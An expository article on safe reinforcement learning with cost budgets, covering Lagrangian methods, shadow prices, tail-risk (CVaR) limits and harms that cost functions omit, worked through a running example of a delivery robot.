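To penalize an agent for injuries in its reward, designers have to decide how much return an injury is worth. They can avoid setting this value directly by recording harm in a cost channel, separate from the reward, and setting a budget for it. The agent then earns as much return as it can within that budget. But any budget that restricts the agent still implies a price for harm, measured in return. That price depends on what the agent gains by doing the harm, and it can greatly understate how bad the harm is for the people who suffer it.

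### The constrained problem

Most work on budgets uses the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It lists the situations the agent may face, the actions open to it, the probabilities of what follows, and the reward. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own budget. With K costs, the agent's problem is to

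maximize J_R(π) subject to J₁(π) ≤ d₁, …, J_K(π) ≤ d_K,

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of the i-th cost over a run, and dᵢ is the budget for that cost. These budgets apply to averages, so they leave room for an occasional run with a very large cost, which takes a different kind of constraint to limit.

Suppose the courier's main road is closed and a cost channel records 200 for each injury. The footpath returns 8 with an expected harm of 4 per trip, and the side street returns 7 with none. The designer sets a budget that limits expected harm to 1 per trip. Always taking the footpath would exceed the budget, so the best policy takes it with probability ¼ and the side street otherwise. Expected harm is then ¼ × 4 = 1, which uses the whole budget, and the mean return is ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 7 = 7.25.

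Such mixing is typical. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of situation and action. Return and costs are then weighted sums of these shares, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. With K budgets, an optimal policy needs to mix at most K + 1 non-random policies. In one of Rawat's examples, banning mixing lowers the return of an agent that runs an engine and has a limited budget for replacing it. The best non-random policy never replaces the engine and returns 3.45. A policy that replaces a worn engine with probability 0.41 uses up the budget exactly and returns 4.67.

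### The case for a separate channel

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but they object that a designer cannot check before training whether a given penalty will produce the intended level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A designer who wants the courier to injure at most one person in 200 trips can write that limit down immediately as a budget, but would need to know the returns of both routes to find the right penalty. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually leads to safe behavior, does not keep the agent within its limits while it is learning.

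They reject risk measures over the return for a related reason. They argue that methods based only on the return from a single fixed reward, whether they limit its variance, set a minimum or apply a risk measure, "inappropriately conflate task performance specifications and safety specifications". This objection goes further than the indifference result, which concerns harms that the reward leaves out. Even if the reward includes injuries, a law-invariant risk measure treats an injury and a commercial loss alike when they reduce the return by the same amount. A designer who wants the courier to be bold about late parcels and careful about pedestrians cannot express that through one setting for caution.

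The main objection to constraints is that a designer still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, just as they can get a reward wrong. Constraints may therefore only move the problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgments can learn cost functions as well. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for hitting a human applies whatever the robot is building. The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't address harms that the cost function omits.

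Their case for a budget, rather than weighing two objectives, rests on the claim that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This fairly describes a motor's temperature limit but not injuries, because a courier that injures one person in 400 trips is plainly safer than one that injures one in 200.

### How an agent learns the price

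The usual way to train an agent under a budget is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It replaces the limit with an adjustable price. With one cost, the agent maximizes

L(π, μ) = J_R(π) − μ (J_C(π) − d),

where μ is the multiplier, a price per unit of recorded cost that can't be negative. (Most papers write λ, the letter used above for the coefficient of exponential utility.) For any fixed μ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − μc, since the term μd doesn't depend on the policy. What remains is to find the right μ.

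Rawat calls PPO-Lagrangian the dominant method in practice. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps and records rewards and costs separately.
2. One critic learns to predict future reward and another learns to predict future cost. From each, the algorithm computes an advantage, which is how far an action's outcome exceeded the critic's prediction.
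3. The algorithm combines the two as A_R − μA_C and makes actions with a high combined advantage more likely.
4. It compares the average cost with the budget and updates the price: μ ← max(0, μ + η(J_C − d)), where η sets the size of the step.

The price μ therefore rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it is under. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) explains why it helps to predict reward and cost separately. A single critic trained on r − μc would have to relearn its predictions whenever μ changed much, which is slow. With separate predictions, a new μ only changes how the agent combines them.

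Suppose the courier trains with μ starting at 0, η = 0.02 and batches large enough that the average harm is close to its expected value. At first harm carries no penalty, so the courier takes the footpath on every trip. The average harm is 4, which is 3 over budget, so μ rises by 0.06 per batch. After five batches μ is 0.30 and the footpath is worth 8 − 0.30 × 4 = 6.8 to the courier, so it switches to the side street. Harm is now 1 under budget, so μ falls by 0.02 per batch and reaches 0.24 after three batches. The footpath is then worth 7.04, and the courier goes back to it for one batch, which returns μ to 0.30.

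This cycle repeats forever. The courier spends one batch in four on the footpath, so its long-run averages are exactly right, with a harm of 1 and a return of 7.25. But it never has a policy of taking the footpath on a quarter of trips. If the designer ends training and deploys the current policy, the robot causes a harm of either 4 or 0 per trip. In a real system the policy changes gradually and may pass through mixtures, but nothing keeps it at the right one. The first five batches also cause four times the harm the budget allows, so the method doesn't fully answer Ray and colleagues' worry about harm during learning.

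Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is a general weakness. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each region. It can meet both requirements by choosing randomly between its two available moves at each step. No fixed weighting of the goals reliably produces this behavior. If one region has a higher weight, the agent neglects the other. If both have the same low weight, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for both regions. At the one weighting in between, every policy scores the same, including those that break the requirements.

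Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier, μ, after deployment. The agent learns in advance how to act at every value of μ, then responds to the current value as part of its situation. If some policy can satisfy the requirements with a margin, and under mild technical conditions, the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with certainty, and a small enough η brings its average reward as close as desired to the best possible. For the courier, this means deploying the cycle itself. Its cost channel must keep working in the street, because the multiplier would fall to zero if injuries went unrecorded.

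### What the shadow price measures

The value around which the courier's multiplier cycles can be calculated directly. At a price μ, the courier takes the better of the footpath, worth 8 − 4μ, and the side street, worth 7. Its best Lagrangian value is therefore

g(μ) = max(8 − 4μ, 7) + μd.

For any budget d between 0 and 4, g is lowest at μ = 0.25, where the two routes are equally good. Its minimum, 7 + d/4, is also the best return the courier can earn within the budget. (These two values are always equal if some policy stays strictly within the budget, as the side street does.) Each extra unit of budget therefore adds 0.25 to the best return. This gain per unit of budget is the shadow price.

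In the courier's example, each unit of harm is a loss of 1 to pedestrians, four times the shadow price. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the budgeted courier yields 7.25 − 1 = 6.25 per trip, less than the 7 it would yield by always taking the side street. If the designer lowered the budget slightly, the courier would lose a quarter of what pedestrians gained.

Harm up to the limit does not reduce the courier's return. Suppose the city puts up railings that halve the injury rate on the footpath, so that expected harm falls to 2 per trip. The courier responds by taking the footpath on half of its trips instead of a quarter. Its return rises to 7.5, and pedestrians suffer as much harm as before. If the harm were subtracted from its return, a footpath trip would be worth 8 − 2 = 6, and the courier would avoid the footpath.

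The table shows what else moves the shadow price. The true cost of a unit of harm is 1 in every row.

| Change to the example | Trips on the footpath | Expected harm per trip | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Footpath returns 9 | 25% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Side street returns 3 | 25% | 1 | 1.25 |
| Railings halve the injury rate | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Budget of 5 | 100% | 4 | 0 |

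Kushwaha and colleagues read a high multiplier as a sign that the agent is sacrificing a lot of reward to reduce a cost. That is correct, but the multiplier does not measure the harm to victims. Many cost channels only count events, which widens the gap between the multiplier and the harm. If the courier's channel counted injuries, with a budget of one per 200 trips, the shadow price would be 50 units of return per injury, while the true harm would be 200. The shadow price would still be 50 if every injury became ten times as severe.

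Caution about the return also changes the shadow price of the cost budget. If a courier maximizes CVaR at 10% across its trips and uses the side street on at least a tenth of them, its worst tenth all return 7. Raising the budget therefore doesn't improve its CVaR until the budget reaches 3.6, and the shadow price is 0 up to that point. Between 3.6 and 4, each extra unit of budget would raise its CVaR by 2.5, even though an injury harms a pedestrian just as much in both cases.

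Still, a designer who has some idea of what harm is worth can use the shadow price to check the budget. The budget is too loose if the shadow price is below the cost of a unit of harm to other people, and too tight if it is above. When the side street returns only 3, for example, the price is 1.25, so the courier should use the footpath more. Adjusting the budget this way gives the same result as charging for the harm and requires the same estimate of what the harm is worth.

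### A carbon budget

Rawat tested the method on a simulated factory with a carbon emissions budget. Each period, the factory makes up to three units and runs on either dirty or clean energy. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit of output and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Units sell for 10 each, storing unsold ones costs money, and demand switches between high and low periods. The budget was 30% of the discounted emissions that the most profitable unconstrained policy would cause. Each learning method ran ten times, and the table gives averages.

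| Method | Return | Emissions | Price of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a budget | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
| Learning with a budget of 31.35 | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |
| Exact solution for the same budget | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |

The budget cut emissions by 71% and the return by 31%. The learned price settled about 17% above the theoretical one. Part of the shortfall in return comes from how Rawat measured it, since the learning runs stopped after 100 periods and the exact solution did not.

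The theoretical price is 1.20 per ton because switching a unit of output from dirty to clean energy costs the factory 3 and avoids 2.5 tons of emissions (3 / 2.5 = 1.20). The calculation does not include an estimate of the damage from climate change, so the same budget would produce the same price whether a ton did damage worth 10 or no damage at all.

The simulation also shows the all-or-nothing response. In the exact solution, the factory chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one situation, which uses up the whole budget. The learning agent learned a policy with no randomness and left some of the budget unused on average. The standard error of 3.60 tons across ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 11 tons, so some runs probably exceeded the budget.

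### When a wrong price does more damage than a wrong budget

A designer could also skip the budget and fix the price of harm in advance. The courier then takes the footpath on every trip if the price is below 0.25, and never takes it if the price is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25 it has no preference, so no fixed price makes it take the footpath on a quarter of trips.

Economists have studied whether a regulator should tax pollution or cap it since Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the regulator knows everybody's costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every cap there is a tax with the same result. But, as Weitzman notes, there may be no price that produces a given quantity if costs and benefits do not curve in the usual way, and the courier is such a case.

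When the regulator is unsure about costs, a fixed price leaves the amount of harm uncertain, and a fixed cap leaves the cost of staying under it uncertain. In Weitzman's example, a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, since some airlines can fly more cheaply than others. But it is better than offering a price per flight and seeing how many planes turn up, because too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless.

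His general comparison comes down to two slopes. Let c be the rate at which avoiding harm becomes more expensive for the agent as it avoids more, b the rate at which each further unit of harm becomes worse for its victims, and σ² the variance of the designer's error about the agent's costs. If both relationships are straight lines, the advantage of the best price over the best budget is

σ² (c − b) / (2c²).

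A price is better when c is larger than b, and a budget is better when b is larger.

For the courier's injuries b is 0, because each injury does the same harm however many there are. A price of 1 per unit of harm then gives the right route whatever the side street returns. The courier should never take the footpath if the side street returns 7, and should always take it if the side street returns 3. With a budget of 1, the courier takes the footpath on a quarter of trips in both versions of the example, which loses an average of 0.75 per trip.

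With noise, by contrast, a slightly wrong price can do far more damage than a slightly wrong budget. Suppose a fleet of couriers makes 100 deliveries a night and earns 1 more for each one that goes down the footpath. Residents hardly notice the first 25 robots, which do 0.1 of harm each, but every robot after that keeps them awake and does 10. The ideal budget is therefore 25. Compared with that, a budget of 27 loses 18 a night, a price of 0.99 per robot sends all 100 down the footpath and loses 675, and a price of 1.01 sends none and loses 22.5. The price is so sensitive to error because b is large near the threshold and c is 0, since every robot gives up the same amount by taking the side street.

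Designers can also misjudge the harm itself. If they count an injury as half as bad as it is, the price is 0.5, and the courier still avoids the footpath, so nothing is lost. If they count it as a fifth as bad, the courier always takes the footpath, and the loss is 3 per trip. With a budget, the loss instead grows by 0.75 for each unit of harm allowed.

Weitzman also argues that finding the right quantity takes, in principle, exactly the same information as finding the right price, which weakens the claim that budgets are easier to set. A budget is easier if a law or standard already fixes the acceptable level of harm, but a designer who has to work out the best level needs to know how bad the harm is and what avoiding it costs. He adds that the choice between a price and a quantity stops mattering if the regulator can keep adjusting either one and producers respond at once. The Lagrangian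 method comes close to this during training, when the algorithm can change the price after every batch. The choice matters again once a robot is deployed with a fixed policy.

### One budget for everybody, or one for each

When a single budget covers harm to several groups, the agent decides who bears it. Suppose the courier can also use a lane that returns 8, as the footpath does, but causes an expected harm of 5 per trip to cyclists. The extra return per unit of harm is 0.25 on the footpath and 0.20 in the lane, so with a pooled budget of 1 the agent uses the whole budget on harm to pedestrians and never enters the lane. If resurfacing then cut the harm in the lane to 3.9 per trip, all the harm would shift at once to cyclists.

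A separate budget of 0.5 for each group prevents this and halves the maximum harm to pedestrians. In the original example, the courier then takes the footpath on 12.5% of trips and the lane on 10%, and earns 7.225 per trip instead of 7.25. Each budget has its own multiplier, which settles at 0.25 for pedestrians and 0.20 for cyclists.

The cyclists, however, are worse off than under the pooled budget. The courier did not harm them then, but now it has an allowance for harming them and uses it. Total harm also grows with the number of groups unless the designer shrinks each budget to match. Harm can still concentrate within a group, for example on the one resident who walks down the footpath every morning. Preventing that would require a budget for each person and a cost channel that records harm to each person separately.

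Economists compare the same arrangements when they study tradable permits, which let firms swap one kind of pollution for another under a common cap. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to these permits and finds that fixed separate limits can be more efficient when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the trading ratios reflect the expected value of each. If the benefits are independent, tradable limits are never the best of the three instruments. Sparing a pedestrian doesn't make sparing a cyclist less valuable, so by this reasoning either separate budgets or prices would work better for the courier than a pooled budget.

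Researchers often pool different kinds of harm into one cost. Safety Gym, a benchmark from Ray and colleagues, reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe event, but in their own experiments they combined all of them into one constraint. The agent incurred a cost of 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source. A robot already inside a hazardous area could therefore knock over a vase in the same step without increasing the cost.

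Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, use separate budgets for a system that answers questions by searching a network of linked facts, because they argue that a single penalty makes it hard to control different costs independently. The system has a separate cost prediction and multiplier for each of three resources: changes to the set of facts under consideration, search steps, and the amount of text passed to a language model. It can run under either budgets or fixed prices without retraining. On one test, its rate of exactly correct answers was 39.3 percentage points higher than that of the strongest comparable system, with 18.6% less delay. The system's operator bears these costs, but the same design would work for harm to several groups.

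### From Safety Gym to current methods

In 2019, Ray and colleagues used Safety Gym to show how much return agents could lose under a cost budget. Three simulated robots (a simple point-like one, a car and a four-legged one) had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards and fragile objects. The budget allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. They trained PPO and a related algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), with and without the Lagrangian method. They also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over 18 environments, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1.

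| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit but lost about 70% or more of the return. CPO kept most of its return but exceeded the limit almost everywhere, probably because of approximation errors. The four-legged robot was the hardest case. It learned to walk well without a budget, but its return was close to zero with either Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues had warned that too severe a fixed penalty can stop an agent from learning anything, and an adjustable penalty evidently did not remove that danger. They ran each method only three times per environment and did not claim to have found its best settings.

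Much of the later work aims to steady the multiplier. The standard update reacts only to the accumulated excess over the budget, so it tends to overshoot and swing back. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues added terms for the current excess and for how fast it is changing, as in the controllers used to regulate temperature. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that also estimates unknown disturbances and compensates for them. Both earlier updates are special cases of this controller, which reduced the swings in simulation but has not yet been tested on real robots.

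Another approach, the augmented Lagrangian, makes the agent respond less abruptly to the price by adding a penalty to the objective that grows with the square of the excess over the budget. Suppose the price is stuck at 0.20, which is so low that the courier would normally take the footpath on every trip. If the designer also subtracts half the square of the excess in average harm, the best policy takes the footpath on about 26% of trips and causes an average harm of 1.05, close to the budget of 1. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines such a penalty with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which here produces actions. Its agent met the safety limits on every task tested and earned higher average returns than the methods it was compared with.

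In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) address harm during training. Before each update, their method finds a small change to the policy that would make it perform worse, then computes the update from that worse version. They show that, in a simplified case, this gives more weight to rare unsafe actions and less to rare safe ones. On two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10, much stricter than the original 25, adding the method to CPO and three newer algorithms improved safety, return or both in every case. But with a Lagrangian algorithm, the balance between return and harm still depended on the multiplier's starting value, which the designer has to choose. Starting the courier's multiplier at 0.30 instead of 0 would have avoided the five opening batches on the footpath.

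Cost budgets also have to work when the environment changes. If pedestrians start using the side street, the courier's old cost predictions are wrong, and most methods need a lot of new experience to correct them. Girstl and colleagues' agent learns where its actions lead separately from the cost of each place, so when costs change, it only has to update the second part. In a simple two-dimensional maze, the agent adapted within a few interactions and otherwise performed about as well as established methods.

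## Limits on rare, large harms in the cost channel

A budget on expected cost is risk-neutral about harm. It gives one injury with a cost of 200 the same weight as two hundred scratches with a cost of 1 each. This is true even if the agent is very cautious about its own return, because that caution doesn't apply to the cost channel.

The budgeted courier shows how much an average can hide. With the main road closed, it meets its budget of 1 by taking the footpath on 25% of trips. It injures somebody on 2% of those, which is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.5% of all trips. Of the worst 1% of trips, half therefore end in an injury and half do no harm, so they average

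½ × 200 + ½ × 0 = 100.

Suppose the designer limits this average to 50. Then at most a quarter of the worst 1% of trips can end in an injury, since ¼ × 200 = 50. Injuries can therefore occur on at most 0.25% of all trips, so the courier can take the footpath on at most 0.25% / 2% = 12.5% of trips. Its mean return falls from 7.25 to 7.125.

A budget of 0.5 on expected harm would have had the same effect, because every injury does the same harm and injuries are rarer than 1%. The two kinds of limit differ when harms vary in size. Suppose a towpath also returns 8, and the robot splashes people there on every trip, doing 4 of harm. Expected harm is the same as on the footpath, so a budget of 1 allows the robot to take either path on 25% of trips. The limit of 50 on the worst 1% allows it to take the towpath every time, because no trip there does more than 4 of harm. Total harm could be four times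 what the budget allowed, so a designer who also cares about everyday harm has to keep a limit on average harm.

The effect of a tail limit also depends on the period it covers. Over 10,000 trips a year, the budgeted courier injures 50 people on average. If the injuries are independent, the worst 1% of years average about 70, only 40% above the mean, while the worst 1% of single trips average a hundred times the mean. A tail limit on totals over long periods therefore matters mainly when harms occur together, for instance because a software fault affects the whole fleet.

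### Four kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares the conditions that designers place on a cost channel. In the table, C is the total harm on a trip. The last column shows what happens if each injury becomes ten times as bad and the limit stays the same.

| What the designer limits | Condition | Footpath trips allowed | Footpath trips allowed if an injury does 2,000 of harm |
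|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E(C) ≤ 1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | P(C ≥ 100) ≤ 0.25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| CVaR of cost | Worst 1% of trips average at most 50 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| Cost at every step | No harm at any step, with certainty | None | None |

Expected cost is the easiest to learn, because the Lagrangian method handles it directly and every run helps to estimate the average.

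A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, recommend it for tasks with a clear failure state, such as a collision. But it ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold, so the table shows 12.5% in both columns. If a run were a whole shift, a courier that had already injured one pedestrian would have no reason under this limit to avoid injuring a second.

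*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of penalty on language-model agents with compute budgets. Agents generally stayed within budget most often under a fixed penalty for overspending. A penalty on both the frequency and the size of overspending came closest, on average, to the best task success within budget.

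Chance constraints are also hard to optimize directly. According to Wachi and colleagues, researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so the substitute is safe, but it can be far too strict. A robot that enters a hazard on 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps meets a 1% chance constraint, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, which is 50 times a limit of 0.01.

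A CVaR limit accounts for the size of the worst harms, but it requires more data. At the 1% level, only about one run in a hundred falls in the tail. The agent must also keep track of how much harm it has already done in a run, because whether another injury adds to the tail depends on that total. Chow and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the agent's description of its situation.

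Limits at every step come in a weak and a strict form. The weak form caps the expected cost of each step, which prevents the agent from concentrating its expected cost in one step but still allows rare injuries. The strict form requires the cost of every step to stay under the cap with certainty. A strict cap of zero rules out the footpath, and would also rule out the side street if there were any chance of an injury there. A higher cap can be lax, since 1 unit per step adds up to 1,000 over a thousand steps.

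Under the strict form, an agent must also avoid situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet but harm is already unavoidable, such as driving too fast to brake in time. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing methods usually either require prior knowledge of what is safe or meet their limits only on average. Their agent learns how well its own policy keeps it safe, and uses that safety value to cap the value it assigns to further reward. They prove that the fully trained policy stays safe in their idealized setting. With neural networks, violations after training were close to zero, but neither result covers harm to people while the agent is still learning.

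### How WCSAC limits the tail

Chow and colleagues gave algorithms for both chance and CVaR constraints and proved that they converge to locally best policies. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, adapted the CVaR constraint to soft actor-critic (SAC), a training method that reuses old experience and rewards some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. WCSAC, short for worst-case soft actor-critic, works as follows:

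1. The cost critic predicts both the mean Q and the variance V of the total future cost of each action.
2. The algorithm treats that cost as normally distributed, so the average of its worst fraction α is Γ = Q + k√V. The factor k depends only on α. It is 0 at α = 1, about 0.80 at α = 0.5 and about 1.75 at α = 0.1.
3. The algorithm then applies the Lagrangian method with Γ in place of the average cost, both in the penalty μΓ on each action and in the updates of the price μ.

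Suppose the limit is 15 and two policies both have a mean future cost of 10, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. A method that uses only the mean would lower the penalty weight on cost for both. At α = 0.1, WCSAC uses the mean cost of the worst 10% of outcomes, which it estimates at about 13.5 for the first policy and 27.5 for the second, so it lowers the weight for the first and raises it for the second.

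Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in a simple Safety Gym task where a robot had to reach a goal near one fixed hazard. Each unsafe step had the usual cost of 1. They trained three agents per method and ran each agent 100 times.

| Method | What it limits to 15 | Mean cost | Average cost, worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC with Lagrangian | Mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
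| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | Worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | Worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | Worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on the mean reduced the mean cost by a third, but the worst tenth of runs became two and a half times as costly as with no limit. Those runs accounted for about 99% of the total cost. However, there were only 30 such runs, and a single badly trained agent could have produced most of them. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 brought the cost of the worst tenth under 15. It gave up little return, given that a robot moving at random scored −20.1. The two milder versions ended far below their own limits, so some of the improvement came from general overcaution.

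The assumption that costs are normally distributed failed on harder tasks. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) compared the original cost critic with one that learns the quantiles of the cost and so can represent a long tail. They set a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst half of runs.

| Task and method | Average cost, worst 50% | Return |
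|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, no limit | 71.6 | 28.9 |
| Reaching goals, normal critic | 38.3 | 19.5 |
| Reaching goals, quantile critic | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| Pressing buttons, no limit | 247.1 | 21.4 |
| Pressing buttons, normal critic | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Pressing buttons, quantile critic | 20.1 | 0.6 |

With the Gaussian critic, the weight on cost soon settled at a low value, apparently because the critic rated an unsafe policy as safe. With the quantile critic, the robot stayed within the cost limit on both tasks but achieved almost nothing in the button task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not make training itself safe and that they have no proof that it converges.

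*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) traces part of the problem to the way WCSAC updates the weight on cost. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays too low and the agent exceeds its cost limit. The paper instead sets the weight from the costs of completed runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, an agent too cautious to discover good behavior. It extends WCSAC with a separate exploration policy, which seeks uncertain situations that might offer high reward at an acceptable cost.

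### When agents can control the tail

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested how well current methods control rare, high costs. The first experiment evaluated agents trained with five standard algorithms, all of which limit expected cost, on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the agents also exceeded the budget on average, so their high costs weren't confined to the tail. The clearest case of a misleading average was CPO, which had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 over its worst tenth of runs.

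Four stronger approaches failed on navigation. They included a penalty driven by the worst recent runs, a quantile cost critic, and an agent that could see how much of its budget remained. As the limits tightened in the main goal-reaching task, the return fell toward zero, while the worst tenth of runs still had costs above about 130.

Simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit did much better. A method adapted from the 2025 work on optimistic exploration kept the worst tenth within budget for every trained agent on three of four such tasks, and still earned high returns. On the fourth, one agent out of five narrowly exceeded the budget, at 28.3. The same method failed on all four navigation tasks in this comparison. Simplified versions of the method also worked on the two running tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried them, so its special features don't explain the successes.

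Their explanation is that an agent can control the tail only if it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can stay below the speed limit and still cover a lot of ground. In one navigation task, only 7% of runs were safe, although some of those earned high returns. The courier meets the condition, since its side street is perfectly safe and returns 7 instead of 8. The explanation is tentative because every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, and the two differ in many ways. When Tetteh and Fleming reduced the number of hazards in a navigation task from eight to one, the cost in the worst tenth of runs fell from 176.9 to 40.9, still above the budget. That test used only one trained agent per setting.

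### Caution about return, caution about harm

In Wang and Chapman's general control problem, the objective and each constraint can have their own risk measure. A designer can therefore choose separately whether the agent is cautious about its return and whether it is cautious about harm, which gives four combinations. In the table, the courier that is cautious about its return uses exponential utility with λ = 0.5.

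| What the courier maximizes | Limit on harm | Footpath trips, main road open | Footpath trips, main road closed | Whom its caution protects from rare, large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Average at most 1 | None | 25% | Nobody |
| Exponential utility | Average at most 1 | 25% | 25% | The owner |
| Mean return | Worst 1% average at most 50 | None | 12.5% | Pedestrians |
| Exponential utility | Worst 1% average at most 50 | 12.5% | 12.5% | The owner and pedestrians |

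WCSAC belongs in the third row. Yang and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a similar critic for the reward could also cover the variability of the return, which would put the method in the fourth row.

Chow and colleagues' method could limit harm to others, but in both of their experiments the constraint covered the decision-maker's own results. In one experiment, the agent had to decide when to buy goods whose price kept changing. Without the constraint, it paid 1.18 on average and 4.46 in the worst 5% of cases. One of the CVaR-constrained agents paid 2.00 both on average and in the worst 5%. The constraint protected the buyer, as in the second row, so a CVaR constraint doesn't by itself mean that an agent is careful with other people.

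When the main road is open, only the couriers that are cautious about their return take the footpath, and they cause as much harm as the limit allows. The tail limit halves the number of injuries that this caution causes, but only a limit of zero would prevent them all.

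## Harms missing from the cost function too

A cost channel protects people only from the harms it records. Suppose the main road is closed, and the courier's cost channel records injuries but not damage to gardens. A shortcut across private gardens returns 7.01, slightly more than the side street. Each trip does damage of 50, to a different garden each time. The shortcut's recorded cost is 0, the same as the side street's, so a courier with a budget always prefers the shortcut.

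A tighter budget then increases the harm. If the budget is 4 or more, the courier always takes the footpath and causes an expected harm of 4 per trip. With a budget of 1, it takes the footpath on a quarter of trips and crosses gardens on the rest, so the expected harm is 1 + 37.5 = 38.5. With a budget of 0, it crosses a garden on every trip and causes a harm of 50, while the cost channel records zero.

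A limit on rare, large costs doesn't help either. The indifference result extends from return alone to return and recorded cost together, so any law-invariant rule based on those two signals treats two policies alike if they have the same joint distribution of both.

### A vase that costs nothing

Safety Gym's cost function leaves out some collisions. In the first constrained level of the goal-reaching task, a robot has to avoid hazardous areas, and the scene also contains a vase. Ray and colleagues state that the robot is not penalized for hitting this vase. It is penalized for hitting vases in the next level, which has more hazards and more vases. The first level of the box-pushing task has a pillar that the robot can also hit without penalty.

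Gaps like these support the objection that constraints only move the specification problem to the cost function. Ray and colleagues conjecture that prohibitions transfer well between tasks. They also expect prohibitions to be easier to learn, because learning usually takes less data when an algorithm uses a problem's structure, and they regard the division into "do"s and "don't"s as useful structure. Amodei and colleagues had similarly suggested that designers could train a separate component for side effects across many tasks and reuse it, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture.

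Reusing a good list of prohibitions across robots saves work, and the list can grow if people add every robot's accidents to it. But every robot that uses the list also shares its omissions. Until somebody reports a wrecked garden, none of these robots will receive a penalty for wrecking one.

### Penalizing change instead of listing harms

Impact penalties avoid the need for a list by charging the agent for changing its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

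r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too.

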